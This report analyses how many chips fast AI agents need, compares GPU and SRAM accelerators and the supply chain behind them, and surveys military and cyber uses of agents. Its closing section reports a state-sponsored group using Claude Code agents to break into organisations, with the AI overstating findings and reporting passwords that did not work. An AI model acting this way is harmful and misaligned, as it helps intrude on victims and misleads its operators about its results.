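When an H200 runs the 70-gigabyte model from the previous section for agents with contexts of 16,000 tokens, each context takes up about 2.6 gigabytes. A single agent gets 66 tokens per second. With 24 agents, the chip reads about 133 gigabytes to generate one token for each agent, so every agent gets 36 tokens per second and the chip produces about 870 in total. Serving a thousand agents at once would therefore take 42 chips at 36 tokens per second per agent, or 1,000 chips at 66.

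This comparison overstates how many extra chips are needed for speed, partly because faster agents finish sooner, so fewer of them run at once. To produce the same amount of text per day, the provider would need 13 times as many chips for the faster service, rather than 24 times.

Splitting the model across several chips makes a far greater difference. Eight H200s working as one server store the weights once instead of eight times, which leaves more memory for the agents' contexts. They also combine their bandwidth, so each round of tokens takes less time. The table applies the same formula to both arrangements, ignores the time chips spend exchanging results, and counts whole servers.

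| Arrangement | Tokens per second per agent | Agents served together | Tokens per second per chip | Chips for 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One H200 | 66 | 1 | 66 | 1,000 |
| One H200 | 36 | 24 | 870 | 42 |
| Eight H200s | 36 | 380 | 1,710 | 24 |
| Eight H200s | 66 | 195 | 1,610 | 48 |
| Eight H200s | 200 | 46 | 1,160 | 176 |
| Eight H200s | 400 | 10 | 500 | 800 |

With split models, 1,000 agents at 66 tokens per second need only 48 chips. Tripling the speed to 200 tokens per second lowers each chip's output by little more than a quarter. The number of chips needed rises steeply near the server's maximum speed, where reading the weights takes up most of the time and the server can handle only a few agents.

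Communication delays between chips make the number of chips needed rise faster as agents speed up. If these delays added half a millisecond per token, a server running each agent at 66 tokens per second would serve 187 agents instead of 195. At 400 tokens per second, it would serve two agents instead of ten, so 1,000 agents would need 4,000 chips.

Long contexts also reduce the number of agents each chip can serve. At 119,000 tokens, the median that Zhu and colleagues recorded, each agent's cache would take up 19.5 gigabytes. One H200 would have room for three agents at 37 tokens per second each, so 1,000 agents would need 334 chips instead of 42. Grouping the chips into servers of eight would reduce the total to about 160. Newer models with more compact caches would need fewer chips.

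*KAIROS* describes a server on which a single H100 ran a 30-billion-parameter coding model for an average of 17 agents at once. The agents took 37 turns on average, but one took 2,518, so the server could not predict how much memory they would need. Slowing the chip too far made unfinished agents pile up until their contexts no longer fit in its memory. The chip then had to recompute old input, which slowed every agent further.

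### Public measurements of the trade-off

SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) report benchmarks for many combinations of chips and software. In one benchmark, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each chip's total output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second. At the higher speed, a provider would need about 30 times as many chips to produce the same total output. Running the same number of agents at once would take about 300 times as many chips, because each agent would also generate tokens about ten times as fast.

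Better software can reduce the trade-off. SemiAnalysis tested TileRT, which replaces the thousands of small programs that a GPU normally runs with one continuous program. With 8,000 tokens of input, TileRT reached 340 tokens per second on eight Nvidia B200 chips, more than twice the 154 tokens per second that conventional software delivered to each user on a newer system, the GB300. But its throughput per chip was a third lower (160 tokens per second, input included, against 240). It can serve only one user at a time on each eight-chip server, and it supports few models.

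These tests use single requests, but a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses agents. It sets a minimum speed and counts how many agents the hardware can serve. Vaughan (2026), in *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck*, matches minimum speeds of 20, 60 and 180 tokens per second to background work, interactive programming and fast modes. At 20 tokens per second, a GB300 system served 57.5 agents per chip with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a very large model with 1.6 trillion parameters. A thousand background agents would therefore need about 18 of these chips.

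### What customers pay for speed

Anthropic's fast mode is about 2.5 times as fast as standard service, and its premium has fallen since February 2026. The table gives prices per million output tokens from Willison (2026), Anthropic and, for Opus 5, Adi's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* (2026).

| Model | Standard | Fast mode | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $25 | $150 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $25 | $50 | 2 |
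| Claude Opus 5 | $25 | $50 | 2 |

Vercel's *Claude Opus 5 (Fast)*, a reseller's product page, attributes the extra speed to allocating more computing power. The price is only a rough guide to how much more. A provider can increase speed 2.5-fold at little cost if its servers are running far below their maximum speed, as in the example's step from 66 to 200 tokens per second. SemiAnalysis thinks fast modes may earn higher profit margins than standard service, in which case the doubled price overstates how many extra chips they need.

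Fast capacity seems to be limited. OpenAI charges a premium for its fast mode, and if a customer's use rises too quickly, it may process the extra requests at standard speed.

Cached input can cost more than output when running an agent. At Opus 5's list prices ($0.50 per million tokens for cached input), the cached tokens in the trace by Vartziotis and colleagues would have cost about $470 and the output about $90. Switching to fast mode mid-conversation costs extra because Anthropic then charges the full fast-mode input price for the entire context. With Opus 4.8 and a context of 119,000 tokens, that charge is about $1.20 before any output.

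### Total demand

Long agentic tasks have grown rapidly since November 2025 and now make up most of the traffic on commercial inference services, according to Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) of SemiAnalysis. They also report that business spending on OpenAI's agents overtook spending on ChatGPT in April 2026.

Forecasts of the computing needed depend heavily on the type of agent. Kim and colleagues considered 71.4 million agent requests per day, one for each person in a low estimate of ChatGPT's daily users. With the 70-billion-parameter model and the agent that used the most energy, the GPUs would draw about one gigawatt, the output of a very large power station. But this forecast uses the measurements without batching. At the rate they measured for ReAct with batching and the 8-billion-parameter model, about 320 of the Nvidia A100 chips they used could answer the same number of HotpotQA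 questions if the requests arrived evenly through the day. Neither figure is a good forecast for coding agents, whose contexts are far longer, but the gap shows that the number of requests alone is a poor guide to the computing needed.

### What brings the number of chips down

The cost of a token is falling. Nvidia says tokens for agentic coding cost up to ten times less on its GB300 systems than on the H200, though this is a manufacturer's best case. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), a test of office tasks such as updating customer records and scheduling meetings, reports that the price of a task at a given success rate fell a hundredfold between 2024 and 2026. Cheaper models and price cuts probably explain part of that fall, so the number of chips needed per task did not necessarily fall a hundredfold. Agentic traffic grew while prices fell, so the lower prices have not reduced demand.

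Smaller models save energy only when tasks are short enough. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (Siraj and Barbati, 2026) gives an example in which a small model uses a tenth of the energy of a large one but gets 95% of steps right instead of 99%. Over 20 steps, the small model finishes 36% of its attempts, while the large model finishes 82%. Counting failed attempts, the small model's energy advantage shrinks from tenfold to about fourfold, and beyond about 56 steps it uses more energy per finished task. The paper's experiments with 15 models showed the same pattern. For each finished task of 20 steps, a model with 3 billion parameters used 10% of the energy of one with 27 billion. When tasks had 100 steps, a model with 1.7 billion parameters used nearly four times the energy of one with 8 billion. Real agents often recover from a failed step, which would let small models keep their advantage on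 longer tasks.

In tests by Kim and colleagues, caching raised the number of agent requests a server could handle by 5.6 times on average, compared with 3% for chatbot requests. Users could save more by starting each task with an empty history. Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that this would have cut their engineer's energy use by about 60%, assuming the agent could do the same work without the old context.

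Giving an agent less text to read may not make it cheaper to run. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed 38% of the text that tools returned to an agent. The bill rose by 7% because the agent took extra turns to work out what was missing and read it again.

Background agents offer the most direct saving, because they can run in large batches at low speed. Anthropic already offers a half-price batch service to customers who can wait. Providers can also use the same chips for fast and slow work. SemiAnalysis describes services that send only urgent requests to fast servers and reassign GPUs as demand changes. Slower work can also save electricity. *KAIROS* reduced an H100's clock speed from 1,680 to 900 megahertz, which cut its energy use by about 30% and barely slowed the agents.

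With these savings, agents do not in themselves seem to need vast numbers of chips. At 57.5 agents per chip, a million background agents would need about 17,400 GB300 chips. By comparison, a single xAI data centre, Colossus, has about 100,000 of the older H100s, according to Kim and colleagues.

The claim holds up better for agents with long histories or very high speeds. A million agents with 119,000-token contexts would need about 160,000 H200s to run the 70-gigabyte model at 37 tokens per second. At 400 tokens per second, even agents with short contexts would need 800,000 H200s, or several times more when delays between chips are included. Better chips and software would lower both numbers, but an operator that wants a million agents at top speed will still need many times more hardware than one that can let them work overnight.

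## Which hardware runs agents fastest, and who can make it?

The fastest hardware for a single agent keeps the model's weights in memory on the processor itself. In recent independent tests, such chips have generated 1,000 to 3,400 tokens per second, compared with roughly 30 to 200 for commercial GPU services. But they hold so little data that suppliers have begun to pair them with GPUs. Both designs depend on the same small group of manufacturers, most of them in Taiwan and South Korea.

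### Two places to keep the weights

GPUs keep a model's weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), on separate chips beside the processor. Nvidia's B200 has 192 gigabytes of HBM. Its successor, Rubin, has 288 gigabytes and a bandwidth of about 20 terabytes per second, two and a half times the B200's. AMD, Google and Amazon also use HBM in their accelerators, for which Ali and colleagues list bandwidths of about 5 to 8 terabytes per second.

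Two other US companies, Cerebras and Groq, use static random-access memory (SRAM) instead. SRAM sits on the same piece of silicon as the arithmetic units, so data travels a very short distance, and the chip can read thousands of small blocks of memory at once. But SRAM takes up a lot of space because it usually needs six transistors to store one bit, while HBM needs one transistor and a capacitor. Groq's first chip held 0.23 gigabytes of SRAM, and the Groq 3, which Nvidia now sells, holds 0.5.

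Cerebras fits more SRAM on each chip by making the chip much larger. Manufacturers print processors on silicon wafers 30 centimetres across and normally cut each wafer into dozens of chips. Cerebras keeps most of the wafer as one square processor of 46,225 square millimetres, with about 900,000 cores and 44 gigabytes of SRAM. The same area of silicon would make about 29 B200s, each of which has two processor dies of about 800 square millimetres. Together, they would have 5.6 terabytes of HBM and read it at about 230 terabytes per second. The Cerebras processor has less than a hundredth as much memory but reads it 90 times as fast.

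The 70-gigabyte model from the earlier examples would need two Cerebras wafers or 140 Groq 3 chips. Two wafers would leave 18 gigabytes free, too little for the KV cache of even one agent with a 128,000-token context. A full rack of 256 Groq chips would have room for two such agents, while eight H200s would have room for 50.

The SN40L chip from SambaNova, another US company, combines half a gigabyte of SRAM with 64 gigabytes of HBM and up to 1.5 terabytes of ordinary memory. Software assigns data to each type of memory in advance. The chip can keep many models ready at once, but its HBM is slower than an H100's.

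### How fast each design writes

The table gives documented speeds for one user. Most come from Ali and colleagues, who separate independent measurements, mainly by Artificial Analysis, from vendors' claims. Nvidia published the figure for the Groq 3 LPX, its name for the 256-chip rack. Peddie, in *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference*, also attributes that figure to Artificial Analysis.

| Hardware | Fast memory | Bandwidth | Tokens per second for one user | Evidence |
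|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU services | 80–288 GB per chip | 3.35–8 TB/s per chip | 30–200 (models of about 70 billion parameters) | Independent |
| SambaNova SN40L | 64 GB HBM per chip | about 2 TB/s per chip | 461 (Llama 3.1 70B) | Vendor claim |
| Groq, first chip | 0.23 GB per chip | 80 TB/s per chip | 284 (Llama 3 70B) | Independent |
| Groq 3 LPX | 128 GB per rack | 40,000 TB/s per rack | 3,400 (Gemma 4 31B) | Independent |
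| Cerebras CS-3 | 44 GB per wafer | 21,000 TB/s per wafer | about 1,000 (Kimi K2.6, a trillion parameters) | Independent |
| Cerebras CS-4 | 44 GB per wafer | 43,200 TB/s per wafer | over 4,400 (gpt-oss-120b) | Vendor claim |

These results are not enough to tell whether Cerebras or Groq is faster, because the tests used different models. The model in the CS-4 test, gpt-oss-120b, uses only about 5 billion parameters per token, so it is much easier to run quickly than Kimi K2.6. The LPX result is also impressive because the test used a 100,000-token context, which is realistic for a coding agent. Nvidia (2026) claims four times the responsiveness of the nearest alternative, but this is the company's own comparison.

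The two kinds of evidence can be hard to tell apart. In 2024 Cerebras announced that it had run a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at 2,100 tokens per second, and credited the measurement to Artificial Analysis. Ali and colleagues call this figure a vendor claim, presumably because they took it from the company's press releases. They also warn against reading too much into the slow speeds of GPU services, which partly reflect how many users each operator chooses to serve at once.

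Memory bandwidth is almost no longer the limit for chips with SRAM. At 21,000 terabytes per second, reading 70 gigabytes takes 3.3 microseconds, which would allow 300,000 tokens per second. Cerebras reported 2,100 tokens per second, or about 6 microseconds for each of the model's 80 layers. Moving results across the wafer and between wafers probably takes most of that time.

Agents would also gain little from another large increase in speed. In the earlier example of a 50-step task with 100 seconds of tool time, going from 1,000 to 3,400 tokens per second would cut the total from 130 seconds to 109, whereas going from 48 to 1,000 saved almost 10 minutes.

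Ali and colleagues put the 2024 price of a CS-3 at $2 million to $3 million and that of a server with eight GPUs at $0.3 million to $0.6 million, a ratio they give as 5 to 10. If running costs are equal and the machines are equally busy, the CS-3 makes cheaper tokens only if its total output exceeds the server's by more than that ratio. The CS-3 can do this more easily when each agent gets tokens faster, because the GPUs' total output falls. In the calculations above, eight H200s produced almost 14,000 tokens per second in total when each agent got 36, but only about 4,000 when each got 400. Ali and colleagues also say that an expensive machine running at 30% of capacity can cost more per token than GPUs at 80%, whatever its speed.

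### Linking GPUs across a rack

GPU makers have narrowed the gap by linking more chips together. In a conventional server, eight GPUs share fast links, but the network between servers is much slower. A model split across two servers has to send results over that network several times per layer, which can cancel the benefit of the extra chips.

Nvidia's NVL72 extends its fast NVLink connections to 72 GPUs in one rack. In the GB200 version, these links carry 130 terabytes per second in total, or 1.8 per GPU, compared with 0.05 to 0.1 for a typical network card. The rack has 13.4 terabytes of HBM and draws 120 to 140 kilowatts, so it needs liquid cooling.

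Very large models benefit most. At 4 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 500 gigabytes. It would fill 12 Cerebras wafers or four LPX racks, but an NVL72 would still have almost 13 terabytes left for agents' contexts.

That spare room matters because, as Zhao and Liu point out, agents can run out of memory capacity before arithmetic or bandwidth. Most of the agents they modelled with a 70-billion-parameter model needed more memory per request than one B200 has. An operator then has to add chips just to hold the contexts, and the arithmetic units on those chips stay mostly idle.

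### Why suppliers began to split prefill from decode

Prefill needs arithmetic and decode needs bandwidth, so a chip that does both always leaves some of its arithmetic capacity or bandwidth idle. Running both on one chip also makes agents wait for one another. For the 70-billion-parameter model on an H100, a new 100,000-token prompt takes at least 7 seconds of arithmetic. The chip either stops generating tokens for its other agents during that time or processes the prompt in pieces, which slows them all down.

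In 2024, researchers built systems that sent the two phases to separate groups of GPUs and copied the KV cache from one to the other. According to Ali and colleagues, these systems handled two to seven times as many requests within the same latency limits. Copying the cache takes time, but for an agent most of the delay comes at the first step. Copying a 128,000-token cache of 20 gigabytes takes about 0.2 seconds over a link that carries 100 gigabytes per second. A typical later step adds 875 tokens, or 0.14 gigabytes, which takes 1.4 milliseconds to copy if the decode chips have kept the rest of the cache.

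Once the phases ran on separate chips, the chips no longer had to be of the same kind. Several suppliers announced mixed systems in 2026:

- Amazon uses its own Trainium3 chips for prefill and Cerebras wafers for decode.
- AMD and Cerebras do the same with AMD's Helios racks. AMD expects the system to be available first through Cerebras's cloud service.
- Intel and SambaNova have a joint design.
- Nvidia combines Rubin GPUs with the Groq 3 LPX.

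Nvidia's system divides the work more finely than the others. According to daily.dev's summary of an Nvidia technical article, the GPUs handle prefill and also the attention calculations during decode, since these need the large KV cache. The Groq chips handle the feed-forward part of each layer, which contains most of the weights. The data for each token therefore crosses from the GPUs to the Groq chips and back in every layer, which makes 160 crossings in a model with 80 layers. At 1,000 tokens per second, each crossing could take no more than about 6 microseconds, even if the calculations took no time, so the links between the racks matter as much as the chips.

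Nvidia had earlier planned a separate chip for prefill, the Rubin CPX. StorageReview reports that its rack appears to have become the LPX rack. The change suggests that Nvidia came to see decode as the more urgent problem.

Cerebras expects its partnerships with AMD and Amazon to deliver up to five times the throughput. Nvidia projects up to 35 times as much throughput per megawatt as its older GB200 rack for models with a trillion parameters, at 400 tokens per second for each user. Nvidia chose a speed at which GPUs look especially weak, because each can serve only a few people at once. The advantage would probably be far smaller for background agents running at 20 or 30 tokens per second. Ali and colleagues predict, but have not tested, that SRAM systems will serve at least five times as many requests per rack as recent GPUs when each token must arrive within 10 milliseconds, but less than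 twice as many when each token can take 100 milliseconds.

### Two large bets on speed

Nvidia licensed the Groq design in a deal that the companies announced in December 2025. Groq describes the agreement as non-exclusive, so it can license the technology to others. Groq remains independent and still runs its cloud service, but its founder Jonathan Ross, its president and other staff moved to Nvidia.

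Press reports, and Ali and colleagues, put the price at $20 billion. Nvidia's annual report gives a lower sum, $13 billion at closing and another $4 billion within a year, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). Nvidia still owed almost all of the second payment in April 2026, according to its next quarterly report. It recorded $2.5 billion of the price as technology and $14.4 billion as goodwill, the accounting term for what a buyer pays beyond the value of the assets it can value separately. The LPX entered full production in August 2026, and Nebius, a cloud company, was the first to adopt it.

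The other bet is OpenAI's agreement with Cerebras. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would add 750 megawatts of Cerebras systems in stages through 2028 to make its models respond faster. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported from Cerebras's filing for its stock market listing that the deal is worth more than $20 billion and that OpenAI may add another 1.25 gigawatts through 2030. According to the filing, OpenAI has also lent Cerebras $1 billion and holds warrants to buy up to 33.4 million of its shares. OpenAI therefore has a financial stake in Cerebras as well as a use for its chips, so the contract is weaker evidence of demand than an ordinary purchase of that size would be.

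Cerebras (2026) says it already runs GPT-5.6 Sol under the agreement at 750 tokens per second, about nine times the speed OpenAI guarantees for its ordinary fast mode. But Cerebras is still much smaller than Nvidia. Its adjusted revenue was $231 million in the third quarter (Wheatley, 2026), while Nvidia's data centre revenue in the quarter to October was $107.6 billion, more than 450 times as much. Cerebras had $26 billion in orders still to fill, much of it from OpenAI.

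### Who makes the parts

No country makes a leading accelerator alone. The shares below are rounded estimates for 2025, and the memory shares in particular may have changed since.

| Stage | Leading firm | Country | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia | United States | 80% of accelerator sales |
| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | 100% of extreme ultraviolet machines |
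| Advanced fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | 90% of the most advanced chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix | South Korea | 50–60% |
| Packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | Most of the capacity |
| Servers | Foxconn | Taiwan | 40% of AI servers |

Nvidia designs its chips but owns no factories to make them. TSMC manufactures them by printing the circuits onto wafers layer by layer. For the finest layers, it uses lithography machines that work with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML makes these machines, and the Dutch government does not let it sell them to China.

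SK Hynix and its two rivals, Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States, make the HBM. They stack memory chips, sometimes a dozen or more, and connect them with thousands of tiny vertical wires. TSMC then mounts the stacks and the processor side by side on a base with very fine wiring, a method it calls CoWoS. Foxconn and other firms, most of them Taiwanese, assemble the finished accelerators into servers and racks.

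TSMC is the hardest of these firms to replace. It makes processors for Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Cerebras, so buyers who switch from one designer to another usually still depend on TSMC. It began producing Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona in 2025, but had to send them to Taiwan for advanced packaging, which it could not do in Arizona at the time.

Electricity has no dominant supplier, but a shortage of it can delay a data centre just as a shortage of chips can. One gigawatt would run about 7,700 of the NVL72 racks described above, which hold about 550,000 GPUs, not counting the power needed to cool the building. The 17,400 chips that a million background agents might need would draw only about 30 megawatts.

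### What limits output in late 2026

Several stages of chip production are short of capacity. Cerebras says supply is limited for HBM, CoWoS packaging and TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which is TSMC's most advanced in wide use for accelerators. Cerebras uses none of these and has an interest in saying they are scarce, but ABC News also reported that demand for processors and HBM has exceeded supply.

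Memory makers produce HBM and ordinary memory in the same factories. They estimate that a gigabyte of HBM uses about three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of laptop memory. New factories take years to build, so until then each gigabyte of HBM made for accelerators means about three fewer gigabytes for the rest of the market.

Memory may therefore be in the shortest supply, but packaging and fabrication capacity could be nearly as scarce. Nvidia's data centre revenue more than doubled in a year despite the shortages, though some of that growth may have come from higher prices.

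Nvidia can also reserve supplies far in advance. In April 2026 it had commitments of $119 billion for manufacturing, supply and capacity. According to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026), the total had reached $390 billion by November, although the two figures may not cover the same things. Smaller buyers have to compete for the memory and packaging that such contracts leave over.

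### Can on-chip memory get around the shortage?

A Cerebras wafer contains no HBM, so in that sense it avoids the memory bottleneck. It also needs no CoWoS packaging, and TSMC makes it on an older 5-nanometre process. The company's chief executive, Andrew Feldman, told analysts in November that long waits for GPUs were creating an opening for its hardware.

Cerebras's design uses SRAM instead of HBM, but it needs far more silicon. If a CS-3 draws about 24 kilowatts, OpenAI's 750 megawatts would power at most 31,000 wafers. That number is manageable, because TSMC's largest plants start more wafers than that in a month. But the same area of silicon could provide the processors for about 900,000 B200s, if enough HBM were available. Newer manufacturing processes would not reduce the silicon needed by much, because SRAM cells have hardly shrunk since the 5-nanometre generation. The CS-4 has the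 same 44 gigabytes of SRAM per wafer as the CS-3 and gets its extra speed by running the same silicon faster.

Cerebras also needs parts that few other companies use, since each wafer requires its own power supply and liquid cooling. It has added production lines at three contract manufacturers and says its manufacturing capacity will grow more than tenfold in 2026. It had just over 600 megawatts of data centre capacity in use or under contract for delivery by the end of 2027, which is less than the OpenAI agreement alone will eventually require.

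In the mixed systems, an operator who buys SRAM chips for decode still needs HBM for prefill, because Trainium3, Helios and Rubin all use it. Nvidia's system also needs HBM for the agents' contexts. Each LPX rack also has 12 terabytes of ordinary memory, which competes with HBM for factory space. If the SRAM chips raise output as much as their makers claim, the operator will need less HBM for each fast agent. For slow agents in large batches, GPUs may remain cheaper, and demand for HBM to build them will continue.

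## What could fast agents do for armed forces and cyber operators?

Agents that run in data centres suit military work that can wait a few seconds or longer, such as planning, intelligence analysis and most cyber operations. They are of little use for steering weapons, which must react within milliseconds. US forces already use language models in targeting, and hackers working for the Chinese state have used agents to break into government agencies. It is much less clear that more chips would give either country a military advantage.

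### How long each task can wait

| Work | Tolerable delay | Example | Where the model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics and planning | Hours | Scheduling fuel deliveries for an exercise | Data centre |
| Intelligence and staff work | Minutes | Summarising new reports for a commander | Data centre |
| Cyber attack and defence | Seconds or less for some responses | Cutting an intruder off from a network | Data centre, with simple responses on the network itself |
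| Weapons control | Milliseconds | Correcting a missile's course | On the weapon |

The 50-step task in the earlier example took about 12 minutes at 48 tokens per second and about 2 minutes at 1,000. Saving ten minutes would matter to an officer who has to brief a commander during an attack, but hardly matters to a planner who needs a fuel schedule by the evening. If the planner wants 100 alternative schedules, separate agents can write them at the same time, which takes more chips but not faster ones.

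A missile that corrected its course 100 times a second would have 10 milliseconds for each correction. The 70-billion-parameter model needs at least 21 milliseconds on an H100 to generate one token, so it would be too slow even if the missile could carry the chip. Weapons therefore rely on ordinary control software and small specialised models on board.

### What radio links and jamming add

Forces in the field often reach a data centre by satellite. A geostationary satellite is about 36,000 kilometres up, so a question takes about a quarter of a second to travel via the satellite, and the answer takes as long to return. Satellites in low orbits cut this to hundredths of a second. Equipment and queues add further delay, but there is little public data on how much on military links.

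How much the half-second delay slows an agent depends on where its tools are. If the data and software are in the same data centre as the model, the delay occurs once, when the user sends the request and receives the answer. If each of the 50 steps has to query a drone, the link adds 25 seconds. That lengthens the task by 3% if the model generates 48 tokens per second but by 19% at 1,000, so a slow link reduces the benefit of a fast chip.

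An opponent can also jam the link by drowning the signal in noise. Radios can often keep working by sending data more slowly, but a 10-megabyte image that takes 0.8 seconds to send at 100 megabits per second takes 80 seconds at 1 megabit per second. If the link fails altogether, no data gets through, however fast the data centre is.

*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) reports that researchers in China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), want to run models on drones and vehicles for this reason. Some argue that DeepSeek's models are small enough, but experts at a PLA artillery academy consider the R1 model too large for small platforms and the V3 model more compact. In fact, both models have 671 billion parameters, so neither would fit on a drone. The experts may have been thinking of the much smaller models that DeepSeek released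 alongside R1. They also warn that V3 reasons less well and sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. Chinese defence institutes that tested the models found that response times fluctuated and results were hard to reproduce when the network was under stress.

### What the United States has fielded

The best-documented military system is Maven Smart System, software from the US company Palantir that shows drone video, satellite images, radar and other intelligence on a single map. Image-recognition models mark possible targets. Users can then compare available aircraft and weapons, order a strike and watch the result. US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, ten times as many as was possible before, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. This count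 doesn't show how many of the targets were correctly identified or what the strikes achieved.

Language models, which were added later, answer analysts' questions and look for patterns across thousands of detections. One anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency estimated that they increased targeting speed fivefold, on top of a tenfold increase from image recognition.

Much of Maven's benefit probably comes from bringing data together. Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, says analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. Palantir announced only in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's models, the first from a leading AI company, to classified networks.

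Human review may already be a tighter limit than computing speed. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* quotes the agency's director as saying that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations per hour. If a team of 20 checked them all, each person would have 72 seconds per recommendation. Faster chips would then only add to the backlog, unless commanders accepted less checking or assigned more people.

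US forces use Maven in every regional command (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026). Agents that watch the battlefield continuously are at an earlier stage. They are part of Agent Network, one of seven projects in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026), as the US defence department now calls itself, adopted in January. The strategy covers agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. In the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials say the agents will scan intelligence and give commanders options "within seconds", but will not select or strike targets on their own. The officials promise testing throughout development and give no measured speeds.

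Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth writes in the strategy that "speed wins", by which he mainly means speed of adoption. He wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. He also promises substantial spending on computing "from datacenters to the edge", but doesn't say how many chips the department needs or how fast its agents should be. Some projects are in classified annexes, so the public strategy gives an incomplete picture of the department's demand for computing.

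AI use has advanced furthest in office work. GenAI.mil, a portal that offers commercial AI models to the department's three million staff and soldiers, had almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). It offered Google's Gemini, and the department added ChatGPT and Grok in August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The number of users does not show how often they use the portal or how many run agents.

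Other plans are less advanced. The US Army's cyber command is expanding its use of agents on its networks but has only "mapped out" a full defensive team of agents, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). Hegseth has proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Officials were still setting deadlines for its creation in December, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

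### What China's armed forces are asking for

Chinese leaders call the PLA's current modernisation "intelligentization". It follows earlier drives to equip the armed forces with modern machinery and then connect them through information networks. According to *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), PLA commanders aim to paralyse an opponent by striking the communications, sensors and command posts that hold its forces together. They want AI to find weak points and speed up their own decisions. They also hope that decision-support software will make up for perceived weaknesses in the officer corps.

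Probasco and her colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington collected more than 9,000 AI-related tenders that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. In one, the PLA sought communications with "low response latency" to support a "collaborative tactical cloud". In another, it sought a system to control more than 80 aircraft over distances of more than 200 miles. A radio signal covers 200 miles in about a millisecond, so jamming and limited link capacity are bigger obstacles to such a system than distance. Most tenders had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the projects were experiments. The tenders do not show which projects worked or entered service.

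Some PLA buyers want language models on Chinese chips. Cheung and Lau found dozens of tenders for DeepSeek-based tools over six months in 2025, though the PLA's procurement site publishes about 25,000 notices of all kinds every day. One of the largest contracts went to a company whose computers mainly use Huawei's processors and Ascend accelerators. Reuters also reviewed tenders and patents and found that organisations linked to the PLA wanted and used Huawei chips, but it could not verify all the tenders that Cheung had seen (Taipei Times, 2025).

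Other buyers want Nvidia chips. McFaul and Bresnick report in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that in May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 H100s to run two Chinese models, one with 70 billion parameters, for research on radar and infrared signatures. Sixteen chips are few by commercial standards, but by the formula in the section on chip numbers, two servers of eight H100s could run the 70-billion-parameter model (70 gigabytes) for about 430 agents at 42 tokens per second, if each agent had a 16,000-token context.

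The largest published count comes from WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026). WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese companies, examined more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 named an accelerator. Nvidia's A100 appeared in 177 records and the newer H100 in 58. A record may cover one chip or hundreds, and some describe failed tenders, so these figures don't show how many chips the PLA has.

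The largest contract in WireScreen's study was worth about $55 million and covered a cluster of 474 computers for the National University of Defense Technology. That is about $116,000 per computer, well below the $300,000 to $600,000 that Ali and colleagues give for a server with eight recent GPUs, so many of the computers probably had fewer or cheaper accelerators, or none.

The tenders show that some PLA units want US chips, although Nvidia's Jensen Huang has argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on them because of the security risk. But McFaul and Bresnick say that their documents cannot establish how many US chips the PLA uses, and that many of the tenders require domestic technology.

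Some of these chips are for work that doesn't involve agents. One PLA cyber unit wanted servers with A100-class chips to run password-cracking software, which mainly needs to do many calculations in parallel. Other units plan to use language models in cyber operations. McFaul and Bresnick describe a tender for a cyber training range that had to work with DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack".

### Agents in cyber operations

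The clearest public evidence that state-linked groups use agents comes from cyber operations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that in September 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group directed Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Agents did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and sustained several operations per second at the peak.

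The group probably achieved that rate by running many agents at once. In the coding records of Zhu and colleagues, the median step used 214 tokens, which would take about 4.6 seconds at Claude Code's median speed. At that pace, about 14 agents could together perform three operations per second.

Faster agents would still have shortened the campaign. In Anthropic's example of one break-in, the agents worked for one to four hours and the human operator for only two to ten minutes. The agents spent an unknown part of that time running scans and other tools, so it is hard to estimate how much time faster agents would have saved. Operators also had to check the results carefully, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work.

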